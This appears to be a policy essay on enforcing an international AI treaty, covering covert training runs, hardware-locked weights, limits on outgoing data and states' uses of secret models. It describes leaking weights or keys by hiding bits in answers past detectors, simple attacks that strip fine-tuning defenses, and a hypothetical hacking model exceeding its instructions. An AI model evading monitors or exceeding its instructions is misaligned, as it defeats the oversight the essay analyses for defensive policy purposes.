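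Memory is another obstacle. Training all the weights of the example model at 14 bytes each would take 7,000 gigabytes, the memory of 88 H100s. But the owner can use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the addition might be the product of two thin blocks, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000, which together contain 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Additions of this size across the whole model would need about 22 gigabytes during training, so the model and its additions could fit on 16 H100s. This method usually works well for teaching a model a narrow skill or changing its behaviour, and less well for teaching it a lot of new knowledge.

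The same limit also allows much more training for some models than for others. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. With 10^23 operations, a developer could fine-tune it on around 520 billion tokens, compared with 33 billion for the example model, which uses all its weights for every token.

The draft sets its limit for a training run, but its definition doesn't specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so an owner could claim that five runs of 9×10^22 were all legal.

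Distillation leaves a bigger gap. If the student is a lawful older model, training it in the example takes only 3×10^21 FLOP, which is too little to require a report. The student could be legal even though it learned from a prohibited model. Negotiators could ban training on a prohibited model's output, but inspectors would then have to establish where the training data came from, and the draft gives them access to the data only for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

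The limit is probably most effective at preventing a model from getting better at long projects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that an attempt at a frontier task can run to more than a million tokens, while the model learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. Per operation, reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining. The 25 billion tokens that fit under the limit would allow the example model 25,000 attempts, which would yield at most 25,000 bits, or about three kilobytes. The comparison exaggerates the handicap, because a few bits can still be valuable if they steer the model towards a strategy it has already partly learned. But an owner with 16 chips couldn't teach the model much about managing month-long projects this way.

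An owner with 10,000 hidden chips could complete even the long reinforcement learning run in the table in 23 days, assuming the same efficiency. The legal limit does little to constrain such an owner, so other countries have to find the chips.

### Using the model for AI research

The most worrying use of the model would be AI research. The owner could run copies of it to look for better training methods, without training it further. Better methods would reduce the computing needed to train the next model, so the owner could train a stronger successor on the same chips. That successor would then be better at finding further improvements.

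Suppose the owner has 10,000 H100s, which could train the example model in about 260 days. If the model found training methods that were three times as efficient, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 87 days. In the full 260 days, they could train one that would have taken 2.7×10^26 operations with the old methods. Human researchers have recently made training about three times as efficient in a year, according to the estimate behind the MIRI draft.

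This would also undermine the draft's restrictions on research. Few people can advance the frontier, which Barnett sees as an advantage for inspectors because a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Aaron Scher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. But 16 chips can run a few hundred copies of the example model. If each copy were as good as one of those researchers, which is a big assumption, a violator could replace most of them without hiring anybody. Barnett concludes that restrictions focused on human researchers would then be far less effective.

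One objection is that ideas about training have to be tested. Many plausible changes make a model worse, and some help a small model but not a large one. A violator with few chips for experiments might have no way to tell which of its many ideas work.

The evidence for this objection is mixed. Scher cites early research suggesting that about two thirds of recent innovations were developed with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and that about two thirds needed fewer than 10^22 operations for their experiments. On those figures, limits on chips would block only about a third of innovations. But he notes that many of the rest had to be tested at a larger scale before anyone could rely on them.

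Research copies, experiments and the final training run also compete for the same chips. If the owner of 10,000 chips reserves a quarter of them for training the successor, the run takes nearly three years instead of 260 days. The owner's researchers would have to make training four times as efficient to get back to 260 days. A state with 100,000 hidden chips would be much less constrained by this competition.

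The work may also need people for longer than the argument suggests. While training Composer 2, Cursor's engineers noticed that the model had started to leave long trains of thought in code comments, or to use the terminal as its only tool. They added rewards to correct these habits. A model might learn to notice such problems in its successor, but if it missed one, the owner could waste months of scarce computing.

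### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

A model that speeds up research doesn't necessarily cause runaway progress. Suppose its copies take six months to double the efficiency of AI software, and this lets the owner run twice as many copies on the same chips. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder the second doubling is than the first.

If the second doubling takes twice as much work as the first, twice as many researchers finish it in another six months, and progress continues at a steady pace. If it takes three times as much work, the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes 13.5, so progress gradually slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If this continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within 24 months, so something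 else would eventually have to slow progress.

Waiting for experiments is likely to limit how much a model can speed up research. If researchers spend 80% of their time thinking and writing code and 20% waiting for results, a model that did the first part instantly would make research five times as fast. If they spend half their time waiting, it would only double the speed. A better model might raise these limits by choosing experiments more carefully, which would reduce the waiting.

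It is hard to tell from past progress which case applies, because developers have added researchers, chips and data at the same time, which obscures how much each contributed. Results from inside a leading AI company would also need some adjustment before they applied to a covert project, because the company's models work alongside many experts and have plenty of chips for experiments.

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Those judgements are now over a year old, and Barnett describes AI companies as racing to automate AI research. A prohibited model might also be better at research than any model available when the experts made their forecasts.

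Commercial developers still seem to regard chips as essential. After twice improving the same Kimi weights, Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says this will take ten times as much total computing and refers to a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s. This suggests that better methods and further training haven't made large training runs unnecessary. It doesn't prove that a successor needs so many chips, because a company that can get them has less reason to economise.

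### Stopping the next model

The value of preventing a successor depends on how many chips the owner has and whether its training methods improve. A successor trained with ten times as much computing as the example model would need 9×10^26 operations. With unchanged methods, 10,000 H100s would take about seven years, which gives other countries a lot of time to find the chips. If the owner's methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years it could use the same chips to train a model equivalent to that successor in about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it could train the successor in 260 days without improving its methods.

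Other countries can monitor some stages of this work much better than others.

| Stage | What the owner needs | What others could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for ideas | A few chips, or many for faster work | Research requests on monitored chips, but little on a hidden cluster |
| Small experiments | Up to about 10^22 FLOP each | Perhaps nothing, unless an insider reports them |
| Larger tests | 10^22 FLOP or more | Code and data on monitored clusters, and otherwise the chips |
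| Final training run | Usually thousands of chips for months | Chip purchases, the site, its power supply and its staff |

The final training run is still the best target for stopping a successor, for the same reasons as with the first model. The owner is also at a new disadvantage, because governments that know about the first model can question the owner's staff, watch its suppliers and look for the chips that trained the model. An agreement to stop using those chips to train new models may also be easier to reach than one to destroy the existing model, because the owner can keep the model it has.

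Larger tests are the next best target. The MIRI draft allows only approved methods in runs of this size, so an unfamiliar method in the code could be evidence of secret research, whether a person or a model came up with it. This works only if the owner needs monitored chips for its tests, because an owner with enough hidden chips could do all its work on those and submit only familiar methods for approval.

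Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than pretraining, because much of it consists of running the model, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* points out. Cursor used separate groups of machines for generating answers and for training. An inspector who saw only the first group might take it for an ordinary service answering customers. Inspectors would have to check whether the answers were going to users or to another cluster, and whether the operator kept replacing the model's weights.

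They also can't rely on a developer to disclose which model it built on. According to eWeek, Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection only after users asked. A state hiding a prohibited model would have a much stronger reason to stay silent. If it released a capable but apparently lawful model, other countries would have to ask whether the declared computing and data could have produced it.

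Stopping successors is therefore most worthwhile when the first model is useful but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and its owner has too few chips to train the next one quickly. It offers less protection if the first model can already cause a catastrophe or can find methods efficient enough to train a successor on an unmonitored cluster. Repeating the example model's original training on 16 H100s would take 450 years. To do it in one year, the owner would need methods 450 times as efficient, which would take between five and six years to develop if efficiency tripled annually. If the model made research five times as fast, that progress would take a little over a year.

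## Safeguards that must be in place before training

A recall of the weights fails because the owner can copy a terabyte unnoticed, and an embargo leaves the owner with the chips it already has. Engineers could reduce both problems, but only with equipment and rules that are in place before training starts. Nobody can add access controls to an ordinary copy of the weights that someone already has on a drive.

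### Weights that run only on designated chips

A developer can encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can use them. Each designated chip holds a key in protected circuits, decrypts the weights inside itself and encrypts whatever it sends out. A copied file is useless without one of those chips. Denying access to chips would then be much more effective, because disabling the designated chips would disable every copy of the model, including those nobody can find.

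*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie a model to hardware. The first relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, so the model calculates correctly only on the matching chip. The second, used by the company Taalas, builds the weights permanently into a chip's circuits. Taalas's chips generate about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as an ordinary AI chip, which may give developers a commercial reason to use them.

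Encryption is the most developed of these methods. Nvidia has built a version of it, called confidential computing, into its chips since the H100. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable intelligence services, points out that commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks. A state that owns the data center can open the chips and spend years studying them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection.

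Researchers are also trying to lock the model itself. *LLA* (2025) shuffles some of the numbers inside a model's calculations, and only an accelerator with the right key can put them back in order. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a network to answer accurately only when a particular device adds a signal to each input. Both designs are meant to make a stolen model useless. They do little against the developer, who may also have an unlocked version. LLA, for example, locks a model only after training, and Taalas needs the weights before it can build them into a chip.

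The lock can restrict the model's owner only if it works during training. The chips would have to encrypt every checkpoint before saving it, and the owner must never have the full key.

### Keys held by two parties

The simplest way to keep the full key from the owner is to split it. The chip generates a random key for the weights and a second random number of the same length, then combines the two to produce a third. The owner gets either the second or the third number, and a rival gets the other. Neither number reveals anything about the key by itself, but a chip that receives both can reconstruct the key.

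If the chips erase the key every day and need both halves again, the rival can stop the model within a day by withholding its half, without having to find any of the copies. As with expiring licences, the rival could also abuse this power.

Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, but both would work for the same laboratory. Under a treaty, rival states would need to approve these operations together, using hardware that both trust. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what AI security needs most. A tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth in importance, and engineers still have to design and build one.

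The weak point is the chip's memory, where the weights have to be unencrypted while the model runs. If the owner reads that memory once, it has a permanent copy of the weights and no longer needs the rival's half of the key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection for the memory as well. They warn that such features take years to develop, so laboratories have to involve chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

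### Limits on data leaving the building

Inspectors could also cap the amount of data that leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

A cap on outgoing data could make a recall believable. If inspectors let out one gigabyte a day during a 90-day training run, at most 90 gigabytes could have left by the end, less than a fifth of the half-trillion-weight model even at one byte per weight. If the inspectors then wiped the machines and obtained a proof of erasure, they would have good reason to think the model was gone. At ten gigabytes a day, 900 gigabytes could have left, enough for a full copy at one byte per weight. Even under the stricter cap, the owner could send out a student model with 50 billion weights, if there was time to train one inside.

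A strict cap on outgoing data is harder to set once the model has customers, because the service has to send them answers. The table shows how long a thief would need to leak one terabyte through a service running on 10,000 H100s, which could generate 4 million tokens per second. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of about 65,000 can carry 16 bits. The figure of two bits per token for compressed text is an assumption.

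| What the thief can send per token | Total rate | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, the size of uncompressed text | 8 megabytes per second | About 35 hours |
| 2 bits, if the cap allows only compressed text | 1 megabyte per second | About 12 days |
| 0.03 bits, hidden in answers that inspectors check | 15 kilobytes per second | About 2 years |

The last row combines the cap with the checks on answers that inspectors could use on declared chips. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes these checks more practical by letting inspectors look at the result after every answer, for as long as they like, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a level they chose in advance. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random numbers used to generate the answers. Some attackers who did know them went unnoticed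 for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

At that rate, leaking the weights might take years, but a 256-bit key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or a dozen pages of text. Leaking the key could defeat the first safeguard, because anyone who already had the encrypted file could then read it.

Some companies already limit outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic does, and they suggest also requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a leak can start only from outside. But Anthropic is protecting its own property, whereas a state that wanted to move a model out could send the requests itself, lay a second cable or have a guard carry out a drive. The limit would constrain such a state only if foreign inspectors controlled every cable and searched everyone at the door.

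### Records that reveal changes

A training log can list the chips used, the operations performed and every checkpoint saved. A program can make the log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so a rival that has received the latest code can tell that somebody has rewritten the record.

Such a log would list the checkpoints that once existed, giving a recall the starting number that inspectors lacked for Iraq's anthrax. It would also help prove how much computation the owner had used. According to Baker and colleagues, chips might record their own activity, or separate devices could intercept the data passing between them. Some of those devices could be added to existing chips, while logging inside the chip might require replacing insecure chips. Neither approach is ready to withstand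 a determined state.

A log only covers what the recorder can detect. If a technician connects a spare drive to the storage system, the chips may have nothing to record. The owner could also cut the recorder's power for a night. Inspectors would see the gap in the log in the morning, but they wouldn't know what data had left.

### Models that resist further training

The last safeguard is built into the model. If it works, someone who steals or downloads the weights can't easily train dangerous abilities into them, which would help countries limit further training after a model has spread.

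The best results so far come from removing text about dangerous subjects before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than related studies had tried. If the example model held out equally long, the attacker would need

6 × (5×10^11 weights) × (3×10^8 tokens) = 9×10^20 FLOP,

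which 16 H100s could perform in 39 hours. The test doesn't show that a model would give way soon afterwards, but it covers much less training than a serious attacker could afford.

Other defences leave the knowledge in the model but are meant to make it hard to extract. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested some of these against two attacks that need no training: removing the pattern in the model's calculations that produces refusals, and writing the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The defences made models safer, but the harmful knowledge remained. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave models that can't be fine-tuned their lowest rating for readiness.

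None of these safeguards restrains a state that trains the model for itself, because it can keep the dangerous text in the training data and omit the defences.

### Plan A's removable data centres

Under Plan A, the deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, progress comes mostly from adding chips. If the deal collapsed after several years, the United States and China would both enter a race with far more chips than they had when they signed it. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

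Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, describes two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is a kill switch, under which American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. This is the expiring licence described earlier, except that the rival country controls renewals.

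The second is meant for governments that don't trust the electronics. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before the other side could take them. A missile strike on a data centre outside Washington could easily start a world war, and he hopes that losing a site in Mongolia would be less likely to start one.

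The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo thinks some would volunteer in return for money and the influence they would gain from also being able to destroy the chips on their territory. He admits that negotiations over who gets this power could fail.

### What a breakdown destroys

Suppose a violator has 10 million H100s in new data centres abroad and 100,000 older ones at home. It starts a prohibited run on the new chips, using ten times as much computing as the example model took. At the earlier rates, the run would take 2.6 days. The rival notices after one day, spends a second day deciding how to respond, then cuts off the codes and seizes the sites.

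The violator has lost 99% of its chips, but it has a checkpoint from a run that was about three quarters complete. If it sent the checkpoint home in time, it can finish the run there on its old chips in about 60 days, instead of the 15 hours or so it would have taken on the new ones. The rival has gained two months to respond, but it will lose its own new data centres if the violator retaliates.

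| Asset | After the breakdown |
|---|---|
| New chips in third countries | Lost, probably on both sides |
| Chips from before the deal | Still available, as the plan intends |
| Weights copied out in time | Still usable on the remaining chips |
| Research knowledge | Still available, including methods the deal had banned |
| Chip factories | Able to replace the lost chips, unless the rival destroys them too |

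In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson expects a violator to continually copy its weights and research findings elsewhere, so that it keeps its lead after losing its data centres. The violator might also have secretly disabled the kill switches or have troops ready to defend the sites. Plan A makes new algorithms public even when it bans their use, so a violator could adopt all the banned ones at once.

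Davidson worries most that the rival won't act. It would have to give up its own data centres, and probably its chip factories and robots, to stop a violator that might keep its lead anyway. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in the plan's figures for 2040 it has a bit over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much once both have lost their new chips.

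If nobody acts, the deal may have made things worse. Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, self-reinforcing AI research would then run 25 times as fast, so a year of progress would take about two weeks.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge, and he wants it that way so that neither side destroys chips over a tariff. But a government may need weeks to decide whether a violation is serious enough to justify destroying them, and the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan hardly explains how such decisions would be made.

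Davidson would start by banning new data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly, so that a violator would have no huge stock of chips to use. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to hold back algorithms because nobody can uninvent them. The breakdown example supports him on that point, since the chips were the only thing the rival could take back.

### Covert projects

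These safeguards apply only to projects that inspectors know about. A covert project would use smuggled chips without locks or kill switches, in a building where nobody limits outgoing data or keeps a log for foreigners to inspect. Kokotajlo's team imagined one beneath a hydroelectric power station. The safeguards would not help recall a prohibited model trained at such a site.

The safeguards still matter when a member uses a declared facility for prohibited work. 80,000 Hours reports the team's estimate that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that countries could declare. A state with a million declared chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days, while 10,000 hidden chips would need 290 days. If the safeguards keep the state from misusing its declared chips, it has to use the hidden ones, which gives other countries most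 of a year to find the project.

Kokotajlo also argues that if a small covert project could still build superintelligence within two years, the large declared projects could do it in months, so controlling those is even more urgent. This is a good reason to start with declared facilities, but it doesn't make the covert project any less dangerous.

A state could also break the safeguards openly by expelling the inspectors and cutting the recorders out of its machines. But the other countries would know that same day, whereas in the embargo example they took six months to notice the hidden project.

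## What a state gains from a model it keeps secret

A government that hides 10,000 chips for most of a year to train a model presumably expects to benefit from it. It can use the model for work that governments already do in secret, mainly hacking, intelligence analysis, weapons research and military planning. It can't sell the model or admit to having it, which rules out most of what companies do with theirs.

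The gain from each is the difference between the prohibited model and the best lawful model the state could have used instead. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because armed forces already use lawful models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's military published over three years. The military's purchases included models trained on American chips or distilled from American models.

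The difference also depends on the agreement, and would probably be smaller under Plan A, where lawful models keep improving. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage there. It is more worried about such a project in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, because by 2040 the covert project might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient while nobody else was making progress.

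### Hacking, analysis, weapons and war plans

The four uses differ in how many chips they need, how soon they pay and how likely they are to expose the model.

| Use | Chips needed | When it pays | What could expose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 16 can do a lot | Days or weeks | More break-ins than human hackers could manage |
| Intelligence analysis | Hundreds, to read a large flow of messages | Days | Acting on information that has no other plausible source |
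| Weapons research | Few for some designs, many for large programmes | Usually years | Tests, purchases and the finished weapon |
| Military planning | From 16 to thousands | Mostly in a war | Very little before the war |

Suppose breaking into a network takes the half-trillion-weight model 100 million tokens of reading, trying things and correcting mistakes. At the rates calculated earlier, 16 H100s could make two to five attempts a day. The state could benefit immediately from a success, for example by stealing weapon plans or gaining access to the controls of a power grid.

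Existing models can do part of this work. Before the US government suspended Claude Fable 5, for example, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw. But writing such code is only one step in an attack, and it doesn't show how often a model would get into a real network that people are defending.

A model might also go beyond its instructions. It could attack an ally as well as a rival, or leave traces leading back to the secret cluster.

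A victim who discovers a break-in may not learn that a model carried it out. The state can pass the break-ins off as the work of its human hackers, as long as there aren't more than those hackers could plausibly carry out. If other countries think it has 200 good hackers, 5,000 break-ins in the same week would be hard to explain. The state may therefore have to use the model far less than it could in order to keep it secret.

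Intelligence analysis is safer in this respect because the results stay inside the agency, but it needs more chips. If the agency intercepts 100 million messages a day, averaging 200 tokens each, the example model would need about 580 H100s to process them as they arrive. With 16 H100s, it could process less than 3% of them, so a program that needs less computing power would have to select the promising ones first.

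A government risks exposing its secret model when it acts on what it learns. In the Second World War, Britain read encrypted messages about enemy convoys in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a convoy, it often sent an aircraft for the crews to see, so that they would think the aircraft had found them. A government with a secret model would need similar cover stories and would sometimes have to leave good information unused.

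*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the world with disinformation and noise. If so, a model better at telling true reports from false ones would be worth more, but cheap tools would also give rivals some of the same advantage.

Weapons research could bring larger gains, but usually much later. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. If that lasted until 2040, ten years would bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. Several countries keep nuclear weapons on submarines because an enemy can't find them there, so better sensors could upset the balance between nuclear powers.

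However, building, testing and installing a new weapon may take longer than researching it. Suppose an undersea sensor network takes two years to design and eight to build, test and install. A model that did the design work instantly would shorten the programme from ten years to eight. The research reveals little, since the state can credit its own scientists, but foreign navies would probably notice ships laying sensors across an ocean. A computer virus or a toxin would need much less construction, which is one reason such weapons worry governments.

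A secret model could be useful for military planning even with few chips. If it can play out one version of a campaign in 10 million tokens, 16 H100s could produce about 55 versions a day and 10,000 could produce nearly 35,000. Planners might discover that their campaign fails whenever a certain port closes, and buy different ships. Outsiders would have almost no way to tell that a model was involved. But planners would learn whether the model's advice was any good only in a war, and generals who don't know where a plan came from may reject it.

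### What secrecy costs

A secret model has few users, so its owner learns about its faults slowly. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in 10 million requests. A public service with 300 million users, each making one request a day, would encounter it 30 times a day. A thousand officials, each making 100 requests a day, would encounter it about once every 100 days, possibly in the middle of an operation.

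Outsiders can't help test a secret model either. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a Chinese model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. In one, the developer publishes the weights, and security professionals work out within days what the model can do. In another, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours. Its owner then has to rely on the few people it trusts to find out what the model can do and where it fails.

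Those people also have to keep the model safe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the security of buildings, hardware and software suppliers, energy, staff, networks and electronic emissions, as well as control of the AI itself. Most of this work needs specialists, which adds to the number of people who know about the model. A government can involve fewer people by leaving some of the work undone, but this makes the model easier to steal.

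Keeping the staff small gives only limited protection against informants. Suppose 20 people know about the model and each has a 5% chance of exposing it in a given year, the rate assumed earlier for hidden copies. Over three years, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 95%. If fear of punishment reduced each person's yearly chance to 0.5%, the three-year chance would still be 26%.

Foreign agencies would also be trying to recruit those 20 people. *Espionage in Our AI Future* argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills the world with noise and perhaps makes electronic communications less secure. But it notes that counterintelligence services could adapt crime-prediction tools to predict where foreign case officers will operate. A state could use its secret model for this, reducing the risk that anyone exposes the model.

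A very small staff can also endanger its own government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few executives or officials could end up controlling the most capable systems, and that they might demand exclusive access on security grounds. A ruler who lets only 20 people use the model has to trust all 20, and few others could tell him if they were misusing it.

The largest cost of secrecy may be economic. Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to create more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). China can pursue most of that with lawful models, so it would lose only what a better model would have added. If the better model would have added even 1% of the $1 trillion, secrecy would cost $10 billion. The state could let a few companies use the model's discoveries without telling them the source, but their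 competitors might want to know how they got their results.

### Half a million hidden chips

A covert project also has far fewer chips than everyone else combined. A supplement to *AI 2040* on covert projects gives one of the more detailed estimates of how many it might have. The supplement is part of a scenario, so its figures are assumptions and model results, though *AI 2040* presents the effects it depicts as predictions of what its plan would lead to.

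They first estimate what share of the world's AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal and the United States never got unambiguous evidence, which gives the range of 0.1% to 1.4% mentioned earlier. They then allow for the chance that somebody finds the chips after the deal begins. Finally, they combine the result with a model of AI progress to estimate how quickly the project could advance, which depends partly on how many new algorithms leak to it from lawful research.

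In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was about 1.5 million before allowing for detection. In the branch that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000, or one in every 400. Roughly half the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so lawful research has about 200 times as many chips as the whole covert project.

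Half a million hidden chips is a plausible number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. But hiding chips from inspectors is harder than getting them past a foreign export ban, and gathering them for a single project would be harder still. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that an American national project could collect about 27 million, 54 times as many as the covert project in the scenario.

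Having only one four-hundredth of the world's chips wouldn't limit the owner's hacking or analysis much. At ten tokens a second each, 500,000 H100s could support up to 20 million workers using the example model, which is more than any intelligence service could supervise. The shortage would be a serious handicap in a race to build better AI, because the other side has 100 million chips for research.

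Even in that race, scarce chips limit new ideas less than they limit large training runs. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he also found that the resources needed for the more demanding innovations were doubling every year. A project with a fixed stock of chips would gradually lose the ability to test such ideas.

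The AI Futures Project is fairly confident that other countries would eventually detect a project of this size. In its scenario, lie detectors and better ways of checking what chips are doing have made it very unlikely by 2040 that a covert project survives. Both technologies still have to be developed. Larsen, who helped write the scenario, says in *Plan A* (2026) that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain quite uncertain.

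### Whether to conceal or reveal it

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines the choice states face in peacetime between revealing a military capability and keeping it secret. A hidden capability can surprise an enemy in war, but a state has to reveal it to deter the enemy or win concessions, and the enemy can then start work on countermeasures. A state therefore has more reason to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job, or if the enemy couldn't do much in response.

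Suppose the secret model finds a way to track a rival's missile submarines. To use invented numbers, say the method would be worth $100 billion in a war if its owner had kept it secret, the chance of war in the next ten years is 10%, and the chance that the method still works by then is 50%. The secret then has an expected value of $5 billion. If the owner could get concessions worth more than that by revealing the method, it would do better to reveal it.

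A state could reveal a submarine-tracking method that its secret model had found without revealing the model. One of its ships might follow a rival's submarine closely enough for the crew to notice, and the government could credit its naval engineers with the method. The rival would learn that its submarines were vulnerable and begin making them quieter. The method would stop working within a few years, but the state would still have the model, which might find another.

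An important difference between a model and most secret weapons is that the model's owner can use up individual discoveries and replace them quickly. An agency that reveals its only way into a rival's network may need years to find a second one, whereas the owner of a good model might need a week. However, each discovery the owner uses adds to the rival's suspicion that something unusual is producing them.

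The last step would be to reveal the model. A bare claim to have one wouldn't be very convincing, since any government could make it. The owner could offer proof by using the model to solve difficult problems that the rival chose, faster than people or lawful models could, but this would also prove that it had broken the agreement. The rival could respond with sanctions, a search for the chips, better defences or a matching response, in which other countries drop the limits and train a comparable model themselves. Full disclosure therefore makes most sense for an owner who thinks others can't catch up soon, or who expects the secret to come out anyway.

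A state could also let rumours about its model spread while officially denying them. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours assume that it does and behave accordingly. Rumours about a model might similarly deter some attacks without the state admitting to inspectors that the model exists. But the rival might also treat the rumours as a bluff, or prepare for a model far more capable than the real one.

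### The dispute over decisive advantage

The strongest reason to build a secret model would be the hope of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a position in which one country so outmatches its rivals militarily that they can't effectively oppose it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Delaney reviews the arguments about whether superintelligence would provide one. He writes about an American lead over China, but notes that the reasoning would also work with the countries swapped.

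The case for a large gain from a secret model rests on rapid self-improvement, which could turn a small lead in AI research into a large one. The leader could use its models to interfere with rival AI programmes while building an economic, then an industrial, and finally a military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons. Forethought describes a leading project running millions of superintelligent systems in parallel.

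A secret project would struggle with the later stages of this plan. In a discussion of the scenario published with the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that a hidden superintelligence would probably have to build robots, then use them to build better robots, more chips and armies of drones. Other countries would notice and bomb the factories. The one exception he allowed was a system that could produce unbeatable tiny machines in a basement without supporting industry. He also thought Plan A would make the later stages easier, because a secret model could take over existing robots and data centres.

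A modest lead doesn't seem decisive at today's pace. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The United States also has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, yet neither advantage has let it dictate terms to China. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, small drones and many other things that would matter in a conflict.

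Defenders of the scenario reply that a gap of a few months could still be fatal. Both views can be right, because they assume different speeds of research. The AI Futures Project's estimates for 2033 have research running 25 times as fast as it does now. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal more than 12 years of progress at the present pace. A covert project would find it hard to reach that speed with one chip for every 200 used in lawful research. It might still have a modest, ordinary lead, which would help it steal secrets and win some negotiations.

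For a state with a large lead, a rival's nuclear weapons become the main obstacle. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of them before the rival realised what was happening and used them. Operators can keep the weapons' control systems off every outside network, which blocks many cyberattacks. He also considers more speculative methods, such as tiny drones that jam the missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks dozens of warheads might still survive and hit the attacker.

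If the rival has 600 warheads and such an attack disables each with 95% probability, about 30 survive. To have an even chance that none survives, the attacker would need to disable each one with a probability of nearly 99.9%. This calculation assumes the warheads fail independently, whereas a single flaw in the command system could disable them all. But the attack would then depend entirely on that flaw, which the attacker couldn't test beforehand without revealing it.

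The leader who ordered the attack would be risking several cities on the advice of a model that few people had tested. A large lead might still be useful without an attack. The model's owner could grow richer and better armed for years, while the rival's arsenal protected the rival from invasion but not from decline. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let the winner get its way with almost no losses. A country might be able to defeat its rival and still decide that the losses weren't worth it. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, so they would have little to deter an attack with unless an ally was willing to retaliate for them.

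Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. He distinguishes this expectation from what would really happen. If a model were secret, such a belief could be dangerous even if it were false, because a rival that discovered the project might take desperate measures against an advantage its owner didn't have.

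An owner that can't control its system may gain no advantage from it. Delaney notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could disempower both the United States and its rival, which would be no better for the rival than an American victory. *AI 2040* says people are unlikely to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if the present race continues.

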